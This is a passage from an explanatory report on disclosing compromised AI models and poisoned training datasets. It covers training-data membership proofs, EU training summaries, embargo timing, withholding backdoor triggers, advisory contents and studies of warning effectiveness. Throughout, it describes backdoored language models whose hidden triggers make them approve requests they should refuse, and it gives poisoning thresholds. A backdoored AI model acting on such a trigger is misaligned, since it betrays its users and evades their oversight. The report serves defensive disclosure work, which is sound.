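A developer can also make later changes to their training list detectable. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues say in *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* that cryptographic techniques can prove whether an item was in a model's training data. The usual building block is a hash tree. The developer hashes every training example, sorts the hashes, and combines them in pairs repeatedly until a single hash, called the root, remains. They publish the root when they train the model. Adding, removing or changing any example would produce a different root.

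A reporter can later send the developer the hash of a poisoned document. If the document is on the list, the developer can prove it by revealing the few other hashes needed to recalculate the root, about 30 for a list of a billion examples. If it isn't, the developer can prove this by revealing the two neighbouring entries its hash would fall between. The reporter learns almost nothing else about the training data, which should make companies more willing to answer. The reporter needs assurance, perhaps from an auditor, that the developer sorted the whole list correctly.

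The chance of forging such a proof is negligible, but it doesn't show that the model was trained on the list. A dishonest developer could publish the root of a clean list and train on something else. Ruling that out would take an auditor who watched the training or a further proof that the training used exactly the listed examples, which would require far more computation.

Proof that the original document is absent also doesn't rule out a translation or a copy with one extra space. An investigator would have to ask about each known variant and would still miss unknown ones.

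Carlini and colleagues propose something similar for datasets, a public log of the links, captions and hashes that each publisher distributes. The log would show whether a publisher had given different users different lists. Users' records could refer to its fixed entries, though the log would not identify the users.

### What the EU's training summaries reveal

Developers of general-purpose AI models in the European Union have to publish a summary of their training content, even if they release the model openly. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name large public datasets, describe their other sources, and say which crawlers they used and when. They also have to list the top 10% of the web domains they copied from, ranked by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. A company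 that modifies someone else's model names that model and describes only the data it added.

A user can learn from the summary that a model might be exposed. If researchers find poison in a large public dataset named in the summary, the user has a good reason to ask the developer which version they used. The summary can rarely clear a model, because the rules do not require developers to disclose the specific works or the exact mix of sources. Developers report the total amount of data only in very broad ranges, and they have to name private datasets from third parties only if it is already public that they used them. An attacker who planted 250 documents on a few small websites would probably not have used a domain in the top 10%.

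The Commission's AI Office can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to provide a proper summary of their training data. But it will not check whether that data included a particular item, so a user cannot ask it to determine whether their model was trained on a poisoned dataset.

Many developers have been slow to publish even this much. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has since found 80, but could find none for another 46 models that it thinks need one. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's summary for Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+, while one summary from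 Pleias, a small French developer, gets an A+ for both. AIAL grades the summaries against the aims of the law, such as helping copyright holders, so even a summary with a top grade may not have enough detail to trace a poisoned dataset.

### A worked example

Suppose a public collection holds 10 million documents. Version 3 adds a subset of 50,000 documents, 2,000 of them poisoned, and version 5 removes the subset for unrelated reasons. A reporter later discovers the poison and has both the trigger and the identifiers of the poisoned documents. Eight developers may have used the collection.

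| Model | What is known about its training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trained from scratch on version 2; file hashes match | Cleared |
| B | Trained from scratch on a French translation of part of version 4; saved identifiers include no poisoned document | Cleared |
| C | All of version 3 | Exposed; test |
| D | A random 10% of version 4; no list of which documents | Exposed; test |
| E | Version 5, but fine-tuned from model C | Exposed through its parent; test |
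| F | "The latest version"; no date or hashes | Unknown; test if possible |
| G | A differently named dataset that copied the subset without credit | Unknown |
| H | A commercial service whose EU summary names the collection but no version | Unknown to outsiders |

Models A and B are clear only of this collection's poisoned subset, so their developers still have to check whether any other dataset they used contains it. Identifiers are worth keeping for cases like Model B, whose developer translated every document. A search for the original hashes would have found nothing, even if the poison had been there.

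Model D probably saw about 200 poisoned documents, and almost certainly between 160 and 240. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor and 250 were enough, so the count is not enough to tell whether D has one. Version 5 is safe, as model E's developer might reasonably believe, but E could have inherited the backdoor from model C's weights.

The developers of C, D and E can test their models with the known trigger. A model that passes is less urgent but may still be compromised, because the reporter may not have found every trigger.

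Model F's developer may be able to find out which version they used from an old backup or a server log. If not, they should test the model as if they had used version 4. H's developer may have complete records and be able to answer within an hour, but a customer can only ask the developer or try the trigger through the service.

Model G is the hardest to find, because its developer has never heard of the collection and would ignore a warning that mentioned only the collection's name. If the renamed dataset is public, the reporter can search it for passages from the poisoned documents. If it is private, only the developer can run that search, and they would need the passages or their hashes.

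## Who should be told, in what order, and what should the warning say?

Once a reporter knows which models and products are exposed, they have to decide whom to tell first and how much to say. For software flaws, the usual answer is coordinated disclosure, which delays the public warning. The reason for that delay applies to some compromised models and datasets but not to others.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

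In the simplest case, a reporter privately tells the vendor (the software's maker) about a flaw. The vendor confirms it and prepares a patch, and the two publish the details on an agreed date. Security researchers call the secrecy before that date an embargo. The embargo protects users because attackers may not know about the flaw yet, and most users can do little about it without a patch.

If a vendor never replies, or a flaw affects dozens of vendors, a reporter can ask for help from a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team forwards each report to the affected vendors as soon as it can and publishes the flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. The team thinks 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organisation and that a shorter one wouldn't help. It may publish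 earlier if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established standard.

PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* reports that much of the industry sets a 90-day deadline, while FIRST, an international association of security response teams, recommends no fixed period.

Before publication, CERT/CC tells people it trusts who can help with the solution. These may include vendors whose products are not vulnerable, outside experts, and operators of critical infrastructure that it thinks is at risk. It gives vendors the reporter's name unless the reporter objects, and it publishes vendors' statements even if they disagree with its findings.

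The international standards on disclosure focus on one reporter dealing with one vendor, so FIRST helped write separate guidelines for cases with many parties. FIRST cites the difficulties with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in an encryption library that much of the web relied on. Each additional party told makes a leak more likely. If a reporter tells 24 companies, and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 38%.

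CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* recommends considering shorter embargoes for larger cases. It also favours short embargoes and more publicity when many users depend on unidentified vendors, because publication helps to find those vendors. Most popular open-weight models are in this position, so even ordinary software practice gives little support for keeping a compromise secret for long.

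### When a delay protects users

CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* describes disclosure as a process in which everyone involved keeps asking what to do with what they know and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The answers depend on the kind of compromise.

OpenSSF normally allows seven days before disclosure when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. That is too long for a malicious file, because users have no patch to wait for and the file's author already knows what it does. OpenSSF will not extend the seven days just because the developers need more time, since each day without a warning adds harm. CERT/CC treats an embargo as pointless once attackers are using a flaw, and a file built to steal passwords is in use from its first download.

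The reporter should tell the hub and warn the public on the same day, as HiddenLayer did with the fake privacy filter. It is reasonable to wait a few hours for a second analyst to check the file, since a false accusation could harm the publisher. Waiting for the hub to remove the page is harder to justify, because people keep downloading the file in the meantime and removing the page doesn't help those who already have it.

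Publishing a backdoor's trigger lets anyone exploit copies of the model that are still running. But users don't need the trigger to stop using the model, so the reporter can publish the model's name quickly and withhold the trigger.

A poisoned dataset creates a similar problem. If the dataset is public and the warning includes hashes of the poisoned documents, anyone can download the dataset, hash every document and find the matches, which may contain the trigger. In the last section's worked example, 2,000 poisoned documents were hidden in a subset of 50,000. The first advisory could tell developers to drop the whole subset, which would remove only 0.5% of the collection and would not reveal which documents were poisoned.

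Secrecy protects the children in illegal images, since an early announcement could tell people where to find the images. The reporter should go first to the police or a designated body and publish once the material is offline. Stanford's report on LAION-5B appeared the day after LAION withdrew its datasets.

| Compromise | Tell first | Tell the public | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | The hub | The same day | Nothing that users need |
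| Backdoor in a model | The hub and a coordinator | Within days | The trigger, for a limited time |
| Poisoned dataset | The hub, the publisher if trustworthy, and a coordinator | Within days | The list of poisoned documents, if it reveals the trigger |
| Illegal images | Police or a designated body | Once the material is offline | The images and their locations |

### Releasing a backdoor's details in stages

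CERT/CC advises reporters not to "tease" by releasing partial information, because even a little can help attackers. This is a serious objection to naming a compromised model while withholding its trigger. An open model's weights are public, so once an advisory names the model, anyone can start looking for the trigger. The success of Microsoft's scanner suggests that a skilled attacker would sometimes find it.

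Staged disclosure still seems better for most backdoors. Naming a backdoored model lets users act immediately, while an attacker still has to find the trigger. Hinting at a software flaw, by contrast, may help attackers while users have no way to fix it. The trigger may stay secret for only a few weeks, but many users could replace the model in that time.

Withholding the trigger also prevents users from testing their own models or blocking inputs that contain it, and they have to take the reporter's word that the backdoor exists. A coordinator can help by reproducing the behaviour and saying so publicly. It can also test publicly available models derived from the compromised one and give their owners the results without revealing the trigger. Most owners of derived models don't need the trigger, but a company that hosts the model for thousands of customers may need it to build a filter.

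The reporter can also prove later that they already had the trigger when they published the first advisory. To do this, they add a long random string to the trigger, hash the result and include the hash in that advisory. When they eventually publish the trigger and the random string, anyone can check that the hash matches. Without the random string, someone could discover a short trigger by hashing millions of guesses.

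If someone exploits the backdoor or leaks the trigger, the reporter has little reason to keep it secret. CERT/CC advises participants to be ready to end an embargo immediately and publish whatever advice they have. The advisory should then include the trigger if knowing it would help users block attacks.

### When the publisher is also a victim

When an attacker steals an honest publisher's password and replaces a sound model with a compromised one, the publisher is one of the first people to tell. They may have a clean copy and know when the files changed, and they may also have a list of users if the repository is gated. Users can go back to the last clean revision instead of waiting for a new model.

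The reporter should contact the publisher by phone or through a security address on the publisher's own website. This is safer than messaging the compromised account, because the attacker may be reading its messages. The reporter should tell the hub at the same time so that it can lock the repository and preserve its records. A public warning can follow within hours and give the range of affected revisions. If that range is still uncertain, the first warning should cover every revision that might be affected, and later updates should narrow the list.

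A reporter may find it hard to tell an honest publisher from a malicious one. A sudden change to a model that had been stable for a year suggests a stolen account, but an employee with access could have made the same change. A reporter who can't tell which happened could contact the company's security team without copying the model's maintainers.

Ordinary software has a good precedent for bypassing the maintainers. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. Someone with a maintainer's access appeared to have planted it, so Freund told the organisations that distribute Linux instead of the project. He published his findings shortly afterwards, on 29 March, and the distributors told users to go back to earlier versions.

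If the reporter can't tell whether the publisher is honest, they should tell the hub and a coordinator first. Contacting the publisher early gives them time to hide evidence if they are guilty, and a short delay does little harm if they are innocent. CERT/CC also suggests having a coordinator pass on the report without the reporter's name if the vendor has a history of threatening people.

### FLARE-AI

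Many AI researchers don't know where to report a problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Nine offered a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only two asked whether the reporter had already told the public or planned to.

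Among the reporting systems the researchers examined in 2025 and January 2026, only CERT/CC's suited an anonymous reporter with a compromised model from an unknown publisher. Only two others allowed anonymity, but Anthropic's form covered only its own systems, and the AI Incident Database did not coordinate with other organisations. Some of these forms may have changed since then.

Only one of the 12, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on reporting sexual imagery of children, which a reporter cannot lawfully attach as evidence.

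Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, coordinators, universities and child-safety groups. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found.

The result is FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting system released on 1 July 2026. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves sexual imagery of children. If the reporter answers yes to the third, the system stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities. The answers to the first two determine which questions appear next. Six fields are required, and a full report has up to 30.

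FLARE-AI lets the reporter download the finished report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators, government agencies and databases. It does not store reports by default. Reports are in a machine-readable format that recipients can convert for their own systems, so the reporter should not have to fill in a different form for each one.

Much of this is not yet working. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the system as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Their paper is also unclear about anonymity, because one appendix requires a reporter identifier while another makes contact details optional.

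FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there will review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This helps because a reporter who has found a problem in one model may not know which other products share it, and CERT/CC can look for them.

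When a reporter names a model, FLARE-AI can suggest its developer and relevant coordinators as recipients, but it is not designed to find the people who fine-tuned or compressed the model. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to handle flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data. The system also preselects likely recipients, so a reporter who suspects the model's developer should remove that developer from the list before sending anything.

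*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a different way to reach more people, by letting organisations subscribe to report tags. Meta, for instance, could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". A company that uses an open model could also subscribe to that model's tag, without telling the hub or the reporter which products contain it. But a company that uses a renamed copy may subscribe to the wrong tag, so the system would need lineage records linking the copy's name to the original's.

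### Two definitions of a flaw

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), which predates FLARE-AI, proposed a formal process for deciding whether a reported problem is a flaw. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits described in the model card. The reporter submits example inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor accepts or rejects the report, and the reporter can appeal to an independent panel.

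The panel is the part of the proposal that would help most when a vendor disputes a backdoor. A vendor might reject a report because every model makes mistakes and a few bad outputs prove little. The panel could examine the vendor's private data without publishing it and decide whether the examples are typical. Competitors at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, tried a version of this process in 2024, with model cards and a panel. Longpre and colleagues see it as evidence that the approach works at scale, but a public contest is an easier setting than a dispute with a company that fears losing customers.

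Cattell and colleagues also want the vendor to keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them on later versions. Once someone has submitted a trigger and the output it produces, a coordinator could likewise test every public model derived from the compromised one.

The process works badly when the publisher is malicious, because the publisher writes the model card and is the first to review the report. An attacker could publish a card stating that the model is experimental and that unusual outputs are outside its scope. Cattell and colleagues would expand the scope to include common uses that a card omits, but users of a model that steals passwords cannot wait for a panel to decide whether it violates its card.

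*FLARE-AI*, which draws partly on the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* by Longpre, Klyman and others, takes a broader approach. Its definition of a flaw covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a safety or security policy, even an unwritten one, so a backdoor qualifies regardless of what its publisher wrote on the card. This definition is better suited to a first warning, although recipients will have to sort through more weak reports. The panel and stored tests would be more useful afterwards, when an honest vendor disputes the finding or releases a replacement.

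### What an advisory should contain

A good advisory lets most readers quickly tell whether they are affected, as the PyTorch notice did. An advisory about a model needs more detail because so many users have copies that were renamed or altered. The table gives an example for an invented model, Clerk-7B, which answers office email and approves routine requests.

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
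| Full name and source | ExampleLab/clerk-7b on Hugging Face; one known copy on Ollama |
| Revisions and dates | All revisions published from 3 March to 9 June |
| Hashes | A SHA-256 hash for every weight file, including those of known derived models |
| Problem | A hidden trigger makes the model approve requests it should refuse |
| Known descendants | Full names of 24 models, with the test result for each |
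| Confidence | Two teams reproduced the behaviour; nobody knows who planted it |
| How to check | Search code, bills of materials and download folders for the listed names and hashes |
| What to do | Stop using the model and review approvals since 3 March |
| Updates | Version 1, with its date, a list of changes and an address for corrections |

The confidence entry should distinguish models that are confirmed affected from those that are only exposed, because owners of the exposed models would have good reason to complain if an advisory called all 24 models compromised.

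The instructions for checking should say that an altered copy may still be compromised even if its hash doesn't match. If the advisory includes the trigger, it should also say how many times to try it, since a weakened backdoor may work only occasionally.

Some users can't stop using a model the same day. An email company might temporarily require a person to confirm every approval, or stop the model from reading messages sent from outside. The advisory should include such measures and make clear that they only reduce the risk.

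Investigators will sometimes make mistakes, so they should plan for corrections before they publish. They should put the changes and a date at the top of the new version and send it directly to everyone who received the old one. If a model turns out to be unrelated, they should keep its entry in the list and add a note clearing it, because deleting the entry would leave people who copied the first list with no explanation. The hub should also restore the model and remove any warning from its page.

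Before publication, the investigators can send a draft to people who may spot errors. CERT/CC suggests marking drafts with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share a document. For instance, "red" restricts it to named recipients, and "clear" allows anyone to publish it. The labels are not legally binding by themselves, so a draft marked "red" should still omit the trigger unless the recipient needs it.

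### Identifiers and "not affected" statements

Security tools work best when every advisory about a problem uses the same identifier. For ordinary software, this is usually a CVE number, the number of an entry in a public catalogue of flaws. CERT/CC sends its CVE records to the catalogue, and from there they go to the US National Vulnerability Database. Many automatic scanners use both the catalogue and the database.

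The CVE definition covers a weakness in a software, hardware or service component that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A backdoor in an otherwise useful model seems to fit, since anyone who learns the trigger can exploit it. Malicious code added to a legitimate product can also qualify, as the xz Utils backdoor did (CVE-2024-3094). A model built only to deliver malware fits less well, because the whole file is the attack, with no weakness to fix. A poisoned dataset also fits awkwardly, because the harm appears in models trained on it.

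The CVE system has little precedent for flaws in the models themselves. Cattell and colleagues counted two machine-learning CVEs in 2024, excluding the many for ordinary software such as PyTorch. Longpre and colleagues repeated the figure in 2026 but cited the same two records, so the true number may be higher. CERT/CC can assign CVE numbers to eligible flaws it coordinates, and Carnegie Mellon University says this will include flaws reported through FLARE-AI.

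OSV, an open database and record format for flaws in open-source packages, is a more natural place to record malware because OpenSSF already uses the format for a collection of malicious packages. However, OSV identifies a package partly by the index it came from, such as PyPI. A record for a model therefore helps only if the format supports the hub that hosts the model and developers' scanners check for models from that hub.

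AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, was made for AI problems and accepts reports about any system. Its record format can describe models and datasets, so AVID is probably the easiest place to record a compromised one. But according to the *FLARE-AI* survey, it does not allow anonymous reports or coordinate with affected companies. A reporter should treat an AVID entry as a public record and send the warning separately. The publisher of an advisory should not delay it to wait for an identifier from any of these databases, since the identifier can be added later.

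A bill before the US House of Representatives could eventually add another database. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have the standards agency NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme and support a national database of AI flaws.

Companies that receive an advisory can reply with a VEX statement, which gives a product one of four statuses: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". A supplier that chooses "not affected" should explain why. For example, if its product contains only a model's name and sends text to someone else's server, the supplier can state that the component is not present. If the product includes the dangerous pickle file but loads only the safetensors version, the supplier can state that the product never runs the dangerous code.

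These standard explanations don't fit a derived model well. Even if its owner has run the trigger 300 times without any effect, the backdoor could still work up to 1% of the time (at 95% confidence). "Under investigation" is a more accurate status until the owner has retrained the model from a clean checkpoint or tested it much more thoroughly. The *FLARE-AI* paper lists different VEX statuses ("exploited, investigating, remediated") and does not mention "not affected", so FLARE-AI's developers should decide how to handle that status before companies rely on it to clear their products.

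### Notices on removed pages

When a hub removes a malicious model, it should replace the page with a short notice. Otherwise, someone whose program fails to download the model will see only an error. They may assume the publisher moved it, search for the name and install another copy of the malware. The fake Qwen2 models and the Ollama copy of a Malspark model show that other copies can remain available.

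A notice also reaches people who installed the model months ago and return to the page for an update or documentation. Software vendors sometimes repair a flaw without mentioning it, and CERT/CC warns that far fewer users install these silent fixes than clearly described ones, because updating takes effort and people need a reason to do it. Someone who sees only that a model's page has disappeared has even less reason to wipe a computer.

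The notice should give the model's full name, the affected revisions, the date and reason for removal, and a link to the advisory. A machine-readable version would let download programs show the reason instead of a generic error. The hub should also block anyone else from taking the name, which would prevent the account reuse that Unit 42 demonstrated. For a dataset with illegal images, the notice should identify the dataset and version but not the location of any image.

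npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, already does something similar. It often replaces a malicious package with an empty placeholder that explains the removal and keeps the name occupied. A model hub could follow this example without storing any harmful files.

The main objection to a permanent notice is that it can damage an innocent publisher. Until someone has confirmed the compromise, the hub could describe the model as "suspended for a security review" and avoid accusing anyone. If the review clears the model, the hub should restore it and leave a dated correction for people who saw the notice.

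### A worked timeline

Suppose an outside researcher discovers the trigger in Clerk-7B. The backdoor is present in every revision, so the publisher may have planted it or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. There is no sign that anyone has used the backdoor. A lineage search finds 24 descendants: 14 quantized copies, six fine-tuned models, three merges and one distilled model.

| Time | What happens | Who learns the trigger |
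|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The researcher reports to the hub and CERT/CC | The hub and CERT/CC |
| Hour 12 | The hub reproduces the behaviour and saves its download records | Nobody new |
| Hour 24 | The hub suspends downloads, posts a neutral notice and tells the publisher | Nobody new |
| Day 2 | CERT/CC tests the descendants that have public weights | Nobody new |
| Day 3 | The owners of the 24 models and other hubs receive a draft advisory | Two hosting companies that need to filter it |
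| Day 4 | CERT/CC and the hub publish the advisory; the hub emails users it can identify | Nobody new |
| Day 14 | CERT/CC publishes corrections and new test results | Nobody new |
| Day 45 | CERT/CC decides whether to publish the trigger | Possibly everyone |

The hub saves its download records before it contacts the publisher because its routine deletions may otherwise remove some of them. It suspends downloads before the advisory is ready to avoid exposing new users while checking continues. If people download Clerk-7B 500 times a day, suspending it after 24 hours instead of on day 4 prevents about 1,500 downloads.

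One of the 24 descendants is gated, and its owner does not reply, so CERT/CC can test only 23. It runs each one 300 times with the trigger, 300 times without it and 300 times with a harmless string in its place, for 20,700 runs in all. At one second per run, a single machine would finish in under six hours. The trigger works on all 14 quantized copies, three of the fine-tuned models and one merge.

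The advisory therefore lists 18 descendants as confirmed affected. It lists six more as exposed: the other five that CERT/CC tested, which gave no response in 300 tries, and the gated model, which is untested. The owners of those six models should still warn their users.

The draft goes to the owners only a day before publication. Longer notice would give them more time to prepare but make a leak more likely, and one of the owners could be the attacker using another account. If somebody starts exploiting the backdoor on day 2, CERT/CC should publish immediately, even though the test results are incomplete.

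On day 10, the owner of one of the fine-tuned models with a clean result shows that they built it from a different model and copied the wrong name into its model card. CERT/CC compares the weights and agrees. CERT/CC marks the model as unrelated in the day 14 version and emails everyone who received the first list.

By day 45, most of the known owners have withdrawn or replaced their models, but the lineage search may have missed other descendants, whose owners cannot test for the backdoor until the trigger is public. If one of the two hosting companies still has thousands of customers on Clerk-7B and no working filter, waiting a few more weeks may be sensible. Otherwise, CERT/CC should publish the trigger, since by then keeping it secret would mainly hinder the owners who have not yet been found.

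## Do recipients act on warnings?

Security warnings usually persuade only a minority of recipients to act. The best evidence comes from controlled experiments in which researchers emailed the owners of vulnerable websites and servers. Owners who got an email were about 2 to 13 percentage points more likely to fix the problem than owners who didn't. These experiments involved ordinary software flaws rather than compromised models, so the exact figures may not carry over to AI, though the reasons the emails failed probably do.

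### Experiments on websites and servers

Some owners fix a problem without being warned, so a fair test of a warning needs a control group. After the Heartbleed flaw became public in April 2014, researchers identified 4,648 contacts for networks that still had vulnerable servers and emailed a randomly chosen half nine days before the rest. After eight days, 39.5% of the first half had fixed at least one server, compared with 26.8% of the half not yet emailed. The second half caught up after receiving the warning.

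Later experiments tested warnings about less famous flaws. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues studied 44,790 vulnerable websites and sent no warning about a randomly chosen fifth of them. Nearly all the sites ran an outdated version of WordPress, a popular program for managing websites. The other 925 were among the most visited sites on the web and had site-specific coding errors that their owners probably didn't know about. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a similar experiment in early 2017, described in *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), on about 24,500 sites that either had outdated WordPress or had accidentally made the full history of their source code public.

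| Problem and year of the experiment | Fixed after a warning | Fixed in the control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 (at least one server, after eight days) | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 points |
| Outdated WordPress, 2016 (after a month) | 25.8% | 23.3% | 2.5 points |
| Site-specific errors, 2016 (after a month) | 12.6% | 2.2% | 10.4 points |
| Exposed source code, 2017 (after six weeks) | 24.1% | 13.0% | 11.1 points |
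| Outdated WordPress, 2017 (after six weeks) | 16.5% | 14.2% | 2.3 points |

Warnings made little difference to whether owners updated their WordPress sites. An update was already available, and many owners installed it without a warning. The researchers suspect that many of the remaining sites had nobody maintaining them.

The site-specific errors are the closest match to a backdoored model. The owners had no reason to suspect a problem and had to develop their own fix because no update existed. Very few owners fixed the error without a warning, so the warnings probably account for most of the repairs. The effect is slightly inflated because nine of the 93 repairs came from a single correction to a script shared by several sites, none of which happened to be in the control group. Without those nine, the repair rate is still 11.4%.

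Replacing a model can take much more work than correcting a script, so the response to an advisory about a backdoor could easily be lower. But the advisory may still have helped even if only one user in ten has stopped using the model after a month, because without it the figure might have been one in fifty.

Campaigns without a control group can look far more successful. Stock and colleagues cite one about servers that attackers could use to flood other machines with traffic. The number of vulnerable servers fell by 90% in seven weeks, but nobody can tell how much of that drop the warnings caused.

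Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, name three obstacles to earlier campaigns: messages didn't reach website owners, owners didn't trust them, or owners didn't think the problem was important. A warning about a model could fail for any of these reasons.

### Messages that don't arrive

In the 2017 experiment, every email bounced for 13% of the sites with exposed source code and 15% of the WordPress sites. Spam filters probably stopped many more emails. Some of the emails contained a tracking image to detect when recipients opened them. For sites with exposed source code, recipients opened about 45% of the emails delivered to Microsoft's mail servers, but only 10% of those delivered to Google's. Google may also block images from senders it doesn't trust, so its true open rate could be higher.

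In the first round, 85% of emails to standard "security@" addresses bounced, compared with 62% of those to "info@" addresses. The contact address in the site's domain registration worked better than either.

Intermediaries often failed to pass warnings on. In 2016, the researchers asked the national computer emergency teams of 20 countries to forward reports to site owners. Eighteen responded, but ten of those never opened any reports. Neither did the five hosting companies with the most affected sites, 2,082 in total. Some hosting companies contacted their customers but threatened to take their sites offline unless they fixed the problem quickly. Another company threatened to sue the researchers' university.

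One intermediary, a closed community of security professionals called Ops-T, did much better. It accounted for about half of the reports opened through intermediaries of this kind for the 925 popular sites. The researchers think trust in the sender may explain this. A reporter who gives a warning to a coordinator should still ask who has received it, because an acknowledgement doesn't show that anyone forwarded it.

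A message from a service that the recipient already uses may work better than an email from a stranger. Stock and colleagues cite earlier research in which Google contacted the owners of hacked websites through its Webmaster Console, a service for people who manage sites. Contact through the console made a clean-up 50% more likely and shortened infections by 62%. Owners who had registered for the service were probably more attentive than average, so the effect of the message itself may be smaller. The results are still a good reason for a model hub to warn its account holders itself.

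Contacting people individually can help, but it takes a lot of work. In 2017, the researchers sampled sites whose owners had shown no sign of receiving the earlier emails and tried to reach 364 of them by other means.

| Method | Sites contacted | Owners who opened the report |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 46 | 8 (17%) |
| Letter | 67 | 10 (15%) |
| Social media | 91 | 12 (13%) |
| Form on the website | 69 | 8 (12%) |
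| Email address found on the website | 91 | 0 |

The work took about 60 hours, and only 19 owners opened the report and then fixed their sites. This stage had no control group, so some of them might have fixed their sites anyway. At more than three hours per repair, this method is too slow for contacting thousands of model users. A phone call is worthwhile for a few important recipients, such as the maintainer of a popular library or a company that hosts the model for many customers.

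### Messages that people don't trust

A warning from a stranger about a security problem looks a lot like phishing. When Stock and colleagues surveyed the people they had contacted in 2017, one said they "had to google you to know it was not phishing". Others disliked having to follow a link to read the details, or had never heard of the university. Most of the 193 people who completed the survey had read the report and fixed their site, so the survey probably missed the people who trusted the email least.

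The researchers also tested several ways to make the email more trustworthy. For sites with exposed source code, the results were:

| Version of the email | Sites fixed |
|---|---|
| Plain text from a named researcher | 25.8% |
| Plain text from "Vulnerability Notification" | 25.8% |
| Plain text with a cryptographic signature | 22.5% |
| Formatted, with the institution's logo attached | 23.2% |
| Friendly message asking for the right contact, with no technical details | 20.4% |

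No version did significantly better than all the others, and the signature clearly didn't produce the expected improvement. People probably can't judge a valid signature from an institution they don't know. The friendly message led the largest share of owners to open the report, but the smallest share to fix the problem. It went to far fewer sites than the other versions, so its result is less certain.

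An email from an impersonal address worked as well as one under a researcher's own name, which is encouraging for reporters who want to stay anonymous. However, both emails came from the same university, so this doesn't show that an anonymous message from an unknown address would work as well.

The evidence on how much detail to include is mixed. For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues warned thousands of organisations about insecure industrial controls, gaps in firewalls and other flaws, and got the best results by writing directly to the registered contact with all the details in the message. When Stock and colleagues later sent fully detailed emails to their 2016 control group, WordPress owners responded less often than those who had received a short message with a link. But the detailed emails also contained several links, which may have triggered more spam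 filters, and went out at a different time.

A sensible compromise is to include the details but few links, so that recipients can check their own files without trusting the sender. The message shouldn't start by asking them to download and run a scanner, because the fake privacy filter also came with instructions to run a file, and a careful recipient should be suspicious of an unexpected email that makes the same request.

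### Warnings that people read but don't follow

Even people who open the full report often don't fix the problem. Among owners in the 2017 experiment who had opened both the email and the report, 74% fixed exposed source code, but only 33% updated WordPress. The researchers later wrote to 360 owners who had read the report and done nothing. Only 15 replied. Six saw no need to fix the problem, some because they planned to stop using WordPress. Others feared an update would break other parts of the site, had forgotten about it, or had never been told about the warning by whoever opened the report.

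Owners who looked after their sites seem to have been more likely to act on the warning. Those who updated WordPress after reading the report had last changed their site's content 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115 days for those who read it but didn't update. Many derived models on a public hub are probably neglected too, because someone uploaded them for a single project and moved on. Their owners may never respond, so the hub itself has to be ready to label or suspend the models.

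People who act usually do so quickly. In 2016, about 30% of WordPress owners who opened the report fixed their site within five days. After that, the remaining owners fixed theirs no faster than the control group. A reminder after two weeks led to more repairs of exposed source code in 2017, but a second reminder two weeks later had no further effect. Li, Durumeric and colleagues found no benefit from repeating a warning. For a compromised model, it seems reasonable to send one reminder, perhaps after a week, and further messages only if the advice changes.

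Some people also follow only part of the advice. Heartbleed could expose a server's secret encryption key, so its owner had to install the update and then replace the key and certificate. Only 10% of sites known to have been vulnerable replaced their certificates, and 14% of those that did reused the same key. Someone who has run a malicious model could make the same mistake by deleting the file without changing their passwords. The advisory should say near the top that deleting the file isn't enough.

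One alternative is to force the user to act. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) examines quarantine, which means cutting off a vulnerable system until its owner fixes it. A hub could similarly stop hosted demos that load a compromised model, or have its download software block the files. This doesn't depend on the user reading or believing an email, but a mistaken accusation would do much more damage because it would stop a working product.

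### Datasets that people keep using

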